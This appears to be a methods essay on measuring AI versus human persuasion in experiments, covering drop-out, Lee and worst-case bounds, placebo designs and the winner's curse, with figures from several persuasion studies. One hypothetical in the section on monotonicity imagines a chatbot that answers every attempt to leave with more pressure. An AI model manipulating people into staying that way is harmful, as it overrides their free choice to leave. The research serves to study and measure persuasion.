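*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that covers half of this design. A Chinese consumer lender took a random sample of borrowers with overdue payments. AI callers rang half of them from day 2 to day 5, human callers rang the other half, and humans handled everyone from day 6. By day 5 the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount, in present value, from the AI group. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely changed for eleven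 months. The AI followed a script from 2021 and 2022, sorted replies into seven broad categories and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, so its poor results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

The lender's upgrades to the AI are more useful here. One of them, in the autumn of 2021, raised collections through day 5 by 3 points. Human callers then collected 3 points less on day 6, because the better AI had left them the harder cases, and the cumulative totals were similar. A manager who looked only at the human callers' stage would have thought they had got worse. Choi and colleagues avoid a related problem by analysing only each borrower's second delinquency in this experiment, since whether someone falls behind a third time may depend on who called the second time.

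### Carry forward some of the people who fail

When researchers impose the gate themselves, such as a minimum trust rating, they can waive it for a random sample of the people who fail. In the example, 600 people fail with the human and 300 with the AI. If one in five of them continues anyway, 120 people in the human arm and 60 in the AI arm reach the final request. Suppose that credulous people who fail comply as readily as credulous people who pass, and that the same holds for sceptical people. Then 24 of the 120 and 12 of the 60 will say yes. Each represents five people who failed, so the estimated number who would say yes without the gate is 130 + 24 × 5 = 250 in the human arm and 190 + 12 × 5 = 250 in the AI arm, a success rate of 25% for both persuaders.

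This shows, without a second draw, that the two persuaders are equally skilled. It also tests the gate. Here, people who fail it comply 20% of the time, less often than those who pass, so it would be wrong to assume that they never comply.

Waiving the gate for everyone would require 900 extra final conversations instead of 180. Sampling raises the standard error of the difference between arms from about 1.9 points to 3.1, because each sampled person counts five times. The bigger weakness is that the design can't bring back people who have closed the browser. Researchers can focus on a random sample of leavers and pay them well to answer a last question, but if half of the sample refuses, the selection problem returns on a smaller scale. The estimate also describes what would happen without the gate. A scammer who drops doubtful targets would never make the extra requests, so the estimate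 shouldn't replace the end-to-end effect.

### Placebo conversations

Canvassers can only reach people who are at home and willing to talk. These people differ from the rest, and if nobody visits the control group, researchers can't tell which of its members would have answered the door. To solve this, canvassers visit both groups, delivering the political message to one and having a placebo conversation about something unrelated with the other. The researchers then compare the people who answered in each group.

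Nickerson compared people contacted about voting with people contacted about recycling during the 2002 primaries in Denver. Rain and a shortage of volunteers limited the campaign to 283 people in the voting group and 273 in the recycling group. Turnout was 48% in the voting group and 39% in the recycling group, an effect of 8.6 points with a standard error of 4.1. Comparing the voting group with unvisited households in the same neighbourhoods gave an effect of 13.2 points, but with a standard error of 10, so that result could easily be due to chance.

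Dropping the people who didn't answer is safe here because the canvasser hasn't yet mentioned either topic when the door opens. It also saves money, because with a placebo the number of people needed grows with 1/A instead of 1/A², where A is the share of people reached. Canvassers must visit both groups, which doubles the visits for a given sample, so the design is cheaper on visits alone when they reach fewer than half the people. Broockman and colleagues add that researchers no longer have to survey anyone who wasn't reached. With a quarter of people reached, $3 per visit, $5 per survey and two follow-ups, costs fall by 88%. They used the method to test whether conversations about abortion changed attitudes, again with recycling as the placebo. After contacting roughly 450 voters, they found no effect and could rule out gains above about 0.05 standard deviations.

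The placebo must not affect the outcome, and it must attract and keep the same kinds of people as the real conversation. Nickerson shows how these requirements can conflict. Someone testing a political documentary could show the placebo group *Shakespeare in Love*, which is unlikely to change political beliefs, but the people who finish it differ from those who finish the documentary. Another political documentary might keep the same kinds of people but change their views.

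In the petition study, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had the control group chat with an AI about recycling, fluoride, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners, so people who dislike talking to machines could drop out of either arm. This design protects less against selective drop-out as the conversation goes on, because a person bored by politics may quit in the treatment arm but would happily discuss sweeteners in the control arm. The plan for *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), an experiment on TikTok and American views of China, includes a test for unequal drop-out rates between placebo and treatment. The test is sensible, but different kinds of people can still drop out of each arm when the rates are equal.

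Placebos have a further limitation when a study compares AI with human persuaders. Each persuader needs its own placebo, and each resulting effect applies only to the people who stay with that persuader. Suppose a persuasive conversation raises compliance by 30 points among the credulous and 5 among the sceptical, whether a human or an AI conducts it. With the audiences from the example, the human's effect over its placebo would be 23.8 points and the AI's 19.3. Both estimates are sound, but the 4.5-point difference between them is due only to who stayed with each persuader.

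### When each participant meets both persuaders

Another way to get comparable audiences is to expose every participant to both the AI and the human persuader, then compare each person's two outcomes. Traits such as stubbornness or loneliness affect both outcomes, so their effects largely cancel out. If the correlation between a person's two outcomes is 0.5, this design needs a quarter as many participants as a two-arm test for the same precision. It also nearly identifies the always-passers, because researchers can see who passes the gate with both persuaders.

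All of that depends on the first meeting leaving the second unaffected. There may be carry-over, for example if a participant who has just given money to one partner feels she has given enough. Randomising the order helps, but averaging over the two orders removes carry-over only if it is equally strong in both directions. The debt experiment gives some reason to doubt that it is. Borrowers whom the AI called first were still more likely to miss later payments a year on, whereas the damage from a weak human first contact, by an inexperienced caller or at a weekend, mostly faded within days. Choi and colleagues caution that even those human calls worked much better than the AI's, so the lasting harm could be due to the AI's calls being ineffective rather than to the caller being a machine.

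A subtler problem is that participants may judge each partner by contrast with the other. A chatbot that replies instantly can make an ordinary human seem neglectful, and a funny human can make the chatbot seem flat, although neither would have seemed that way alone. If participants talk to the partners one after the other, researchers can check for both effects by analysing only the first conversations, which amounts to a normal two-arm test.

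That check is unavailable when participants talk to both partners over the same period, as in the week-long texting study by Gressel and colleagues. The partners also compete for the participant's time, so a chatbot that always answers may win trust partly by taking up time the participant would have spent texting the human. Drop-out is also a bigger problem, because when a participant quits over one partner, the result for the other is lost too.

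### What a gate should select on

The petition study is the best reason to hesitate before gating on attitude change, which many teams would naturally do by carrying forward the people whose ratings changed after the conversation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who gave 17,950 responses. Each participant rated a petition and the organisation behind it, chatted with an AI for about seven minutes, rated both again and then had the chance to sign. The first experiment crossed five AI models with three persuasive instructions, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. Drop-out after assignment was 4.0% in the first experiment and 2.9% in the second, with no sign that it varied by model or strategy.

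The persuasive chats raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while an instruction to mix all the strategies freely raised it by 23.7.

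Both correlations rest on few points, so a moderate correlation remains possible. A rough calculation gives a 95% range of −0.5 to 0.6 for the first, with 15 points, and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, with eight. The effects on signing also varied little, which makes any correlation harder to detect. There is better evidence for separate mechanisms in how much participants said they had learned, which correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes in both experiments (0.87 and 0.85) but showed little correlation with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

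These correlations are between conditions, so they are most relevant to teams that use attitude scores to choose which prompt or model to carry forward. Such a team would probably have picked the issue-facts strategy. The correlations don't show whether the people who change their minds are the ones who act. In an exploratory analysis, the study found that attitude effects were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while effects on signing were concentrated among people who did.

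An invented case with 400 supporters and 600 non-supporters shows how that could affect a gate. The AI raises signing by 20 percentage points among supporters and 5 among non-supporters, which makes 110 extra signatures. It shifts the attitudes of 10% of supporters and 40% of non-supporters. If the people whose attitudes shift respond to the request like everyone else in their group, a gate on attitude change passes 280 people and keeps only 20 of the 110 extra signatures. Choosing 280 people at random would have kept about 31.

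Larger effects on attitudes sometimes come with larger effects on actions. In the comparison with professional canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's advantage on attitudes extended to real donations. But they had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that earlier work had found effective for getting people to act, so the result doesn't show that an AI chosen for its attitude scores would have raised as much.

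If a gate imitates one from real life, such as whether someone answers a stranger's message, it should work as it does in life, and the final analysis should include everyone who was randomised. If the gate exists only to save money, selecting people by prior support or another trait measured before randomisation is safer than selecting by anything the persuader can change, and carrying forward a random subset is safer still. When the final outcome is an action, a small action is a more plausible gate than a rating, but the team should still carry forward some people who fail the gate to test whether the small action predicts the final one.

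| Question | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much more does the AI achieve in total? | Randomise at the start and measure everyone | Needs many people when few reach the last stage |
| Who persuades better among people with a given prior trait? | Gate first, then randomise | Covers only people who pass the screen |
| Who makes the better final request? | Randomise again at the gate | The answer depends on who opened |
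| Does the advantage lie in opening or closing? | Cross openers with closers | Small cells, and a handover that people may notice |
| Does the gate shut out people who would comply? | Carry forward a random sample of those who fail | Cannot bring back people who have left |
| Does the message change those who will talk to this persuader? | Placebo conversation | AI and human audiences may still differ |
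| Does the same person respond differently to each persuader? | Everyone meets both, in random order | Carry-over and contrast |

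## Measuring drop-out and bounding the damage

Whichever design a team chooses, some participants will quit after being assigned to an arm. The team then has to work out how many left each arm, when they left, and how much their missing answers could change the result.

In *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, Zhou and Fishbach (2016) ran standard psychology tasks with online samples, and 30% to 50% of participants quit before the end. People also quit at different rates in different arms, which produced strange findings. In one experiment, imagining putting on eyeliner appeared to make people lose weight, presumably because men, who weigh more on average, were more likely than women to quit the eyeliner arm.

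Another of their false findings is more worrying because it sounds reasonable. Explaining one's views on gun rights seemed to make people less favourable to guns. According to Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, 36% of participants left the arm that involved writing a justification, while nobody left the arm with no writing task, and most of those who left opposed gun control. Talking to a chatbot and talking to a person also involve different amounts of waiting, reading and typing, so drop-out can distort a comparison between them in the same way, and nobody may think to check a plausible result.

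### Counting losses by arm and stage

The basic diagnostic is a count of how many people remain in each arm at each stage. Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023), in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, recommend plotting drop-out question by question for each arm, and provide free software for it. Here is an invented example:

| | AI arm | Human arm |
|---|---|---|
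| Assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Matched with a persuader | 995 | 880 |
| Still talking after three exchanges | 930 | 825 |
| Answered the final request | 900 | 800 |
| Complied | 270 | 200 |

The human arm lost 200 people, twice as many as the AI arm, but this doesn't show that the human persuaders were dull, because 120 of the 200 left before talking to anyone. Once conversations began, the AI lost 95 of 995 people (9.5%) and the humans lost 80 of 880 (9.1%), although the 880 had already shown that they were willing to wait. A team that wants to reduce the imbalance should hire more persuaders or shorten the wait, rather than rewrite the human persuaders' instructions.

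Lo and colleagues make a similar distinction between the content of a treatment and its delivery. In a simulated example, 20.3% of the treated group and 10.2% of the control group go missing. The plot shows that treated respondents 50 to 125 all went missing, which suggests a technical fault during that period. If a fault removes people regardless of how they would have answered, the study loses precision but the comparison stays fair. Lo and colleagues consider such harmless losses rare, and give the example of an alarm that empties a laboratory. Waiting for a human partner is also a delivery problem, but it isn't harmless because it removes impatient people in particular.

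### Why equal drop-out proves little

Teams usually use logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of leaving differ between arms, to test whether assignment predicts drop-out. A non-significant result is only weak evidence that drop-out is balanced. With 1,000 people per arm and about 10% leaving, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.8 percentage points, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 2 points. Reporting the difference with its confidence interval is better, because readers can then see how large an imbalance is compatible with the data.

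The team should also compare the starting traits of the people who finish in each arm. In the earlier case where 500 people finished in each arm, a perfect measure of credulity taken before assignment would have classed 80% of the human's finishers as credulous, compared with 50% of the AI's. If the team had only a yes-or-no question that classifies 60% of people correctly, those figures would be 56% and 50%, and a standard test would miss the difference about half the time, even though the human's misleading 9-point lead would be just as large.

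*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) shows that equal drop-out rates rule out selection bias if assignment affects staying in only one direction (monotonicity). Comparing starting traits partly tests this assumption, but it works only if people who would stay only with the AI differ on some measured trait from those who would stay only with the human.

Sometimes few questionnaires cover the trait that matters. Joe and Leif (2020), in *Data Replicada #6*, repeated an experiment in which some participants described three occasions when resources were scarce and others described three things they had done last week. Everyone then judged the quality of ten computer monitors from their prices. As in the original study, the scarcity group linked price to quality less closely. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than in the original.

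However, many more people had quit the scarcity arm. Joe read all the written answers and found that 23.4% of the people who remained in the scarcity arm had not sensibly followed the instructions, compared with 11.1% in the other arm. Joe's explanation is that honest participants struggled to recall three episodes of scarcity and gave up, while people who only wanted the payment typed anything and carried on. Careless participants also rated the monitors less sensibly, which weakened the link between price and quality in the scarcity arm. The effect did not appear among people who had written sensible answers. The original researchers replied that the share of poor answers had not differed between the arms in their own data.

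The same could happen in a persuasion test if careless participants can sit through a chatbot's long messages without reading them, while a human partner would notice and end the chat. The AI arm would then keep more people whom nobody could have persuaded.

Reducing total drop-out doesn't necessarily fix this. Zhou and Fishbach halved drop-out with two instructions, one of which told people how important it was not to quit midway, but they call this remedy partial. Joe and Leif ran another study with 2,101 people. They gave half of them a tedious vowel-counting task first, hoping that careless participants would leave or fail before assignment. Drop-out fell sharply, but many more people still left the scarcity arm than the other, and they called the result inconclusive.

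### Drop-out in two studies of AI persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested whether a short warning makes people harder for a chatbot to persuade. The warning explained that developers and others can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut attitude change by 48.1%.

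In the second experiment, 7.9% of the people who saw no warning dropped out after assignment, compared with 10.3% of those who saw the general warning and 11.6% of those who saw a more specific warning that also revealed which way the chatbot would argue. Orchinik and Rand compared drop-out for each warning with the control arm in each experiment and found no significant difference, though the specific warning was close to significance (p = 0.064). When they repeated the analysis without the specific-warning arm, they got a reduction of 45.9%, almost the same as before.

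This is better practice than most, but the reanalysis is weaker evidence than it might seem. If the arms were about equal in size, the 3.7-point difference in drop-out between the specific-warning and control arms has a 95% interval from just below zero to 7.6 points, so the data are compatible with a sizeable imbalance. Leaving out the specific-warning arm also doesn't address the general-warning arm, where drop-out was 2.4 points higher than in the control arm. The first experiment is stronger evidence because only 21 of 2,013 people left after assignment, about 1% of each arm, and the warning still reduced persuasion.

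It also matters who left. If the warning drove away wary people who would have resisted the chatbot anyway, those who stayed were easier to persuade, and the second experiment understates the protection. The experiment overstates the protection if impressionable people left instead.

The other case comes from the reviewers' reports that *Nature* published alongside *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's American experiment, a chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. One reviewer objected that people who choose to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. Another asked when people had dropped out, because those who carried on might be more amenable to chatbots.

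In Lin and colleagues' study, 2,306 of the 2,457 people who answered the opening questions finished, a loss of 6.1%. The platform saved only complete conversations, so the researchers could not tell when people had left. Neither the candidate the chatbot favoured nor the type of argument predicted who left, though the confidence interval for the candidate comparison includes a difference in drop-out of about 2 percentage points. More than 20 starting traits were also well balanced across arms among those who finished. About six weeks later, 1,936 people (84% of the finishers) returned for a follow-up, and there was again no sign that their arm had affected who returned.

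These checks cover the comparison between the Harris and Trump chatbots, where we would expect similar drop-out because both persuaders were the same kind of software. They don't answer the reviewer's wider worry. Lin and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more also tended to change their views more. If distrustful people quit both arms equally, tests comparing the arms would find no difference, but the measured average would still overstate the effect on everyone who began. The bias is probably small because so few people left. Even if none of the 151 who left would have changed their views, the average effect would fall by only about 6%. In response to the objection about who chooses to take part, Lin and colleagues added a caution to the paper that people who opt into AI studies may show larger effects.

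In the next round, the first reviewer asked for a CONSORT-style flow diagram showing exclusions, drop-outs and return rates. Lin and colleagues added one for each of their four experiments.

### Lee bounds

When drop-out differs between arms, a team can calculate how much it could have changed the result. In the invented flow count above, 270 of the 900 people who finished with the AI complied (30%), compared with 200 of the 800 who finished with the human (25%). The raw gap is 5 points in the AI's favour, which would be statistically significant in an ordinary test (p ≈ 0.02).

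Lee bounds give the lowest and highest effect on always-passers consistent with these counts. Under monotonicity, the 800 people who finished with the human would also have finished with the AI, so they are all always-passers. Because the arms started out alike, about 800 of the AI's 900 finishers are always-passers, and the other 100 would have dropped out with the human. We can't tell which 100 they are, so we calculate the effect on the always-passers twice, assuming first that those 100 had the highest outcomes among the AI's finishers and then that they had the lowest.

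- If all 100 complied, removing them leaves 170 of 800 always-passers complying with the AI, or 21.25%. The effect is 21.25 − 25 = −3.75 points.
- If none of the 100 complied, removing them leaves 270 of 800, or 33.75%. The effect is 33.75 − 25 = +8.75 points.

Ignoring sampling error, the true effect on always-passers lies between −3.75 and +8.75 points. Sampling error widens that range to roughly −9 to +13. The true effect could therefore be a small disadvantage, even though the observed 5-point advantage is statistically significant.

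For ratings on a scale, the team sorts the AI arm's ratings and trims either the top or the bottom. The share to trim is the difference in finishing rates divided by the higher rate, here (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.9, or 11.1%. If the human arm had kept more people, the team would trim that arm instead. Lee proves that no method using the same data and assumptions can give a narrower range.

Lee developed the method to study the Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. A randomised study could compare everyone's earnings, but hourly wages exist only for people with jobs, and the training affected who had one. Ninety weeks after assignment, about 54% of wages were missing, but the bounds still put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%, because almost the same share of each arm was in work. The width of Lee bounds depends on the difference in drop-out between arms,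 so they can be narrow even when total drop-out is large. A range this narrow depends heavily on monotonicity, because without it the arms could have equal employment rates but different kinds of people in work.

Applying the method to the AI-literacy study gives a rough idea of how much drop-out could have mattered. In the second experiment, 92.1% of the control arm and 88.4% of the specific-warning arm stayed, so the method would trim 4% of the control arm. The reported standard error implies that attitude changes had a standard deviation of about 25 points. If they followed a bell curve, trimming would move the control average by about 2.2 points in either direction. The specific warning's estimated effect, a 3.5-point reduction in attitude change, would then be between 1.3 and 5.7 points. Drop-out alone probably didn't create the effect, although the range includes zero after allowing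 for sampling error. A few people with very large attitude changes would widen the range.

### Worst-case bounds

Always-passers may not be the group a team cares about. Worst-case bounds, which Lee attributes to Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski, cover everyone assigned and need no assumption about why people left. They fill in the missing answers with the most extreme possible values. In the example, 100 answers are missing from the AI arm and 200 from the human arm.

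The case least favourable to the AI assumes that everyone who dropped out of the AI arm refused and everyone who dropped out of the human arm complied. Compliance is then 270 of 1,000 against 400 of 1,000, a difference of −13 points. The most favourable case assumes the reverse, which gives 370 against 200, or +17 points. The range is 30 points wide, the sum of the two drop-out rates (10% and 20%). For the Job Corps four years after assignment, the same approach put the effect on wages between −75% and +80%.

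A team needs worst-case bounds when it wants to know how people who dropped out would have answered, for example, a question about their beliefs. If dropping out counts as refusing, as with a donation, no outcomes are missing, and the end-to-end effect is 27% minus 20%, or 7 points.

Getting answers from some of the leavers can narrow the range considerably. If the team pays the 300 leavers to answer one last question and 80% of them do, only 20 answers remain missing in the AI arm and 40 in the human arm, and the range narrows from 30 points to 6. This assumes that people give the same answer later as they would have given at the time.

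### When a pushy AI breaks the assumption

Lee bounds can fail when the AI keeps some people in the conversation and drives others away. For example, a chatbot might answer every attempt to leave with another question and a reminder of what is at stake. Polite people who would have left a conversation with a human may feel unable to go, while people who hate pressure, and who would have finished with a relaxed human, close the window. The AI may still keep more people overall, but the people who finish with the human now include some who would not have finished with the AI and so aren't always-passers.

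Even if just 20 in every 1,000 people would finish with the human but not with the AI, there are 780 always-passers rather than 800, and the team has to trim 120 people from the AI arm and 20 from the human arm. The range, which was −3.75 to +8.75, widens to about −6.4 to +11.5.

The bounds are wider still without a limit on how many people would finish only with the human. Lee describes a version by Zhang and Rubin that doesn't require monotonicity, as long as the two finishing rates add up to more than 100%. In the example, 100 people left the AI, so at most 100 could have finished only with the human, and at least 700 are always-passers. The effect on them could be anywhere from −18.6 to +24.3 points.

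No test can prove monotonicity, because nobody can observe the same person's first conversation with both persuaders. A team can still look for signs that it fails by asking leavers why they left, which Lo and colleagues recommend doing during a pilot, and by reading the last messages before each exit. If leavers in the AI arm complain of pressure while those in the human arm complain of boredom, the assumption is in doubt.

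### Steep gates

Lee bounds are of little use for a gate that stops many people. In the earlier example of credulous and sceptical people, 70% pass with the AI, 40% pass with the human, and the true effect on always-passers is zero. Only 190 of the AI's 700 passers complied, and trimming has to remove 300 of the 700. If those 300 include all 190 compliers, no always-passer complied with the AI, compared with 32.5% with the human, and the effect is −32.5 points. If they include none, 190 of the remaining 400 complied, or 47.5%, and the effect is +15 points.

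| Percentage points, AI minus human | 90% and 80% finish | 70% and 40% pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gap among those who remain | +5 | −5.4 |
| End-to-end effect | +7 | +6 |
| Lee bounds on always-passers | −3.75 to +8.75 | −32.5 to +15 |
| Always-passers without monotonicity | −18.6 to +24.3 | −100 to +100 |
| Worst case for everyone assigned | −13 to +17 | −54 to +36 |

For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of Lee bounds is at most the difference in pass rates divided by the lower rate. Pass rates of 90% and 88% give bounds at most 2.3 percentage points wide, but rates of 8% and 5% can give bounds 60 points wide. A strict gate can therefore make the last stage almost uninterpretable even when the pass rates differ by only a few points, and a larger sample doesn't narrow the bounds. Reporting the end-to-end effect or randomising again among those who pass is better in such cases.

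Information collected before assignment can narrow the bounds, because Lee's result also holds within groups of similar people. Suppose the team in the 70% and 40% example knows who is credulous. Among credulous people, 400 pass with the AI and 300 with the human, so trimming 100 from the AI group gives bounds of −20 to +13.3 points. Among sceptical people, 300 pass with the AI and 100 with the human, so trimming 200 gives −10 to +20. Weighting these bounds by the 300 credulous and 100 sceptical always-passers gives −17.5 to +15. This range is almost a third narrower than the original, but still too wide to rank the two persuaders.

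Monotonicity then has to hold within each group, but its direction can differ between groups. A team could assume that the AI keeps more young people while the human keeps more old people, as long as it trims the arm that kept more people in each group. The groups have to be large enough to estimate their pass rates reliably. The team should choose them before seeing the results, since otherwise it could keep trying groupings until the range excluded zero.

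### Weighting and selection models

Other methods give a single estimate instead of a range, but they need stronger assumptions. Inverse-probability weighting counts each remaining person more heavily if people like her tended to leave. In the human arm of the 70% and 40% example, 60% of credulous people stay, so each counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67 people. Only 20% of sceptical people stay, so each counts as five. The 120 credulous people who complied then represent 200 people and the 10 sceptical people represent 50, for a total of 250 out of 1,000. The same calculation for the AI arm also gives 250, so the false gap disappears.

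Weighting works here because credulity is the only trait that affects both leaving and complying, and the team has measured it perfectly. In general, the method assumes that people who left would have answered like people in the same arm with the same measured traits who stayed. Lo and colleagues point out that researchers have to judge whether this assumption holds, because testing it would require the missing answers.

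Weighting by an imperfect measure can leave most of the bias in place. If the questionnaire correctly classifies 80% of people as credulous or sceptical, weighting gives compliance rates of 30.3% for the human and 26.4% for the AI, so the false gap shrinks only from 5.4 points to 3.9. Large weights also make estimates less precise, because a few people stand in for many. If a whole group has left, weighting can't replace it.

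Weighting depends on the model including the right traits, whereas worst-case bounds need no such model, so Lo and colleagues suggest using both. Hackenburg and colleagues did so for the follow-up to their expert-persuader experiments, and the AI kept its advantage.

Selection models, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, allow leavers to differ from stayers in unmeasured ways. They use one equation for whether a person stays and another for how she responds, and estimate how the unmeasured influences on the two are related. Reliable estimates require a variable that affects whether people stay but doesn't directly affect their answers. Lee couldn't find one in the Job Corps data. Education, criminal record and past employment all predicted who had a job, but each could also affect the wage.

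An experimenter can create such a variable by randomising the payment for finishing. Suppose that, for every 1,000 people assigned to the human, 800 finish when the bonus is £1 and 900 finish when it is £3, while the number who comply rises from 200 to 216. Of the extra 100 people who finished because of the larger bonus, 16% complied, compared with 25% of the other 800, so reluctant participants seem harder to persuade. A selection model extrapolates from this pattern to estimate how many of the 100 who left even with the larger bonus would have complied.

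The calculation assumes that the bonus doesn't change anyone's answer. That is hard to defend if the final request is for part of the bonus, because people with more money can give more. Extending the pattern also requires an assumption about its shape, and Lee notes that a single two-level variable like this one can't determine the result without one. Standard selection models also assume monotonicity, so they don't solve the problem of the pushy chatbot.

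### What a report should publish

Researchers often leave out even basic counts of drop-out. Lo and colleagues checked all 131 experimental articles that the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published from 2014 to 2021. They found that 78 did not mention drop-out, 33 acknowledged that some had occurred, and only three clearly analysed and accounted for it. The journal has published reporting standards, so other journals may well do worse.

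For a yes-or-no outcome, six numbers are enough to calculate every figure in the table of bounds above: how many people each arm started with, how many finished and how many complied. A staged evaluation should publish these numbers and a few more:

- the number of people recruited, and the number lost to each screen before assignment;
- for each arm, the number assigned, matched with a persuader, past each gate, present at the final request and back at follow-up;
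- the number of people with each outcome at every stage where the study measured one;
- the reason for each loss after assignment, separating people who quit from those whom a timeout, a persuader or the researchers removed;
- the difference in drop-out between arms, with a confidence interval;
- the starting traits of everyone assigned and of those who remained, by arm.

For ratings, the report should also include anonymised individual scores or their full distribution, because trimming depends on the extreme scores, which readers can't work out from an average.

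Teams have to arrange some of this before the study begins. The platform must save unfinished conversations, which Lin and colleagues' platform did not do. Some survey companies share data only on people who finish, so Lo and colleagues advise researchers to negotiate in advance for at least basic information about everyone who started.

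## Choosing the human persuaders and AI systems to compare

Even when a test loses no participants, its results can vary widely depending on who does the persuading. The human persuaders, who serve as the baseline, may be unmotivated online workers or debating champions. Hackenburg and colleagues tried five kinds of human persuader, and the AI's lead on attitudes ranged from 4.1 to 8.2 points. The AI persuaders can vary too, since a team can choose from many models and write any number of instructions for each.

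Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues write in *This House Debates AI* that most evidence on AI persuasion comes from single messages or from comparisons with weak human baselines. They instead ran 100 six-turn debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model and 20 experienced debaters. Five debates per person are too few to tell which of the 20 is best. This difficulty is common because a team that wants strong human persuaders has to identify them first, usually from only a few conversations per candidate.

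### Why the best persuader falls back

A persuader's score over a few conversations depends partly on her ability and partly on luck in whom she meets. Top scorers have usually had more than their share of luck, and because luck doesn't repeat, their next scores tend to be closer to the average (regression to the mean). A team that picks the top scorer and treats her first score as a measure of her ability will therefore tend to overestimate her, an error known as the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the winner's observed performance is biased upwards and that ordinary confidence intervals are no longer valid because they ignore the selection.

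Suppose 100 people each ask ten participants to sign a petition. Ninety of them are ordinary persuaders who succeed 20% of the time, and ten are gifted and succeed 40% of the time. The team invites back everyone who collected at least five signatures. On average about seven people qualify, roughly three ordinary persuaders who were lucky and four gifted ones. Their success rate is 55% in the first round and falls to 31% when they talk to new participants.

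The selection did work, because the chosen humans succeeded 31% of the time on the retest, well above the 22% average for all 100 people. But if an AI succeeds 35% of the time, the chosen humans are 20 points better than the AI by their first-round scores and 4 points worse by their retest scores.

More conversations per candidate reduce the problem. If each candidate had asked 50 participants and the team had invited back those with at least 16 signatures, about 12 people would have qualified, nine of them gifted. Their success rate would have fallen only from about 40% to 35%.

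*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with the same bias in online experiments, distinguishes several ways to measure it, and two of them give different answers here. The winners' first-round rate of 55% is 24 points above what those same people can do, but only 15 points above what the best persuaders in the pool can do. The 24-point gap matters for predicting how the chosen people will perform, while the 15-point gap matters for estimating how good humans can get, because more than half of the gifted persuaders were not chosen.

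Choosing the best of several AI prompts can also exaggerate the AI's effect, a bias known as the winner's curse. Suppose twelve prompts all shift attitudes by 10 points, and a team tries each on 200 people whose individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points. By luck alone, the top-scoring prompt will appear to shift attitudes by about 13 points. If the team then compares that figure with the average for unselected humans, about 3 points of the AI's apparent lead are luck. The same bias arises when a team tests several models and reports the top one.

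A team can correct for selection statistically. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with many treatments, describes shrinkage as a partial remedy. Shrinkage moves each score towards the group average, and moves it further when the score is based on less data. In the petition example, a standard version would keep about 18% of each person's distance from the average and so cut the winners' 55% to 28%, close to the true 31%. Zrnic and Fithian's method gives valid intervals for a winner or for the top few candidates. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, correct the estimate by deliberately adding randomness to the choice of winner. These methods are useful when a team can't collect more data, but a fresh sample is simpler and needs no model of how ability varies.

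### Five kinds of human against AI

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap or keeping the monarchy, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The team didn't tell participants whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

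The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. In the attitude experiments, they all received the same instruction to supply information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, had found this instruction most effective.

The random laypeople were 132 online workers who could earn a £10 bonus for finishing in the top tenth. The 87 selected laypeople qualified through the four-round elimination tournament, in which 1,154 entrants held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 participants.

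The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Forty-three of them returned for the second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the participant, and see what the AI would have written at any point. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

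| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
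| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' live practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted attitudes by 13 to 14 points in every comparison (the sum of the last two columns). Its uplift is half as large in the last row as in the first, almost entirely because the humans in the last row were more persuasive.

With coaching, the debaters wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on attitudes rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

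### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The AI had an advantage in speed and length. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The second experiment therefore included a constrained AI, which waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words.

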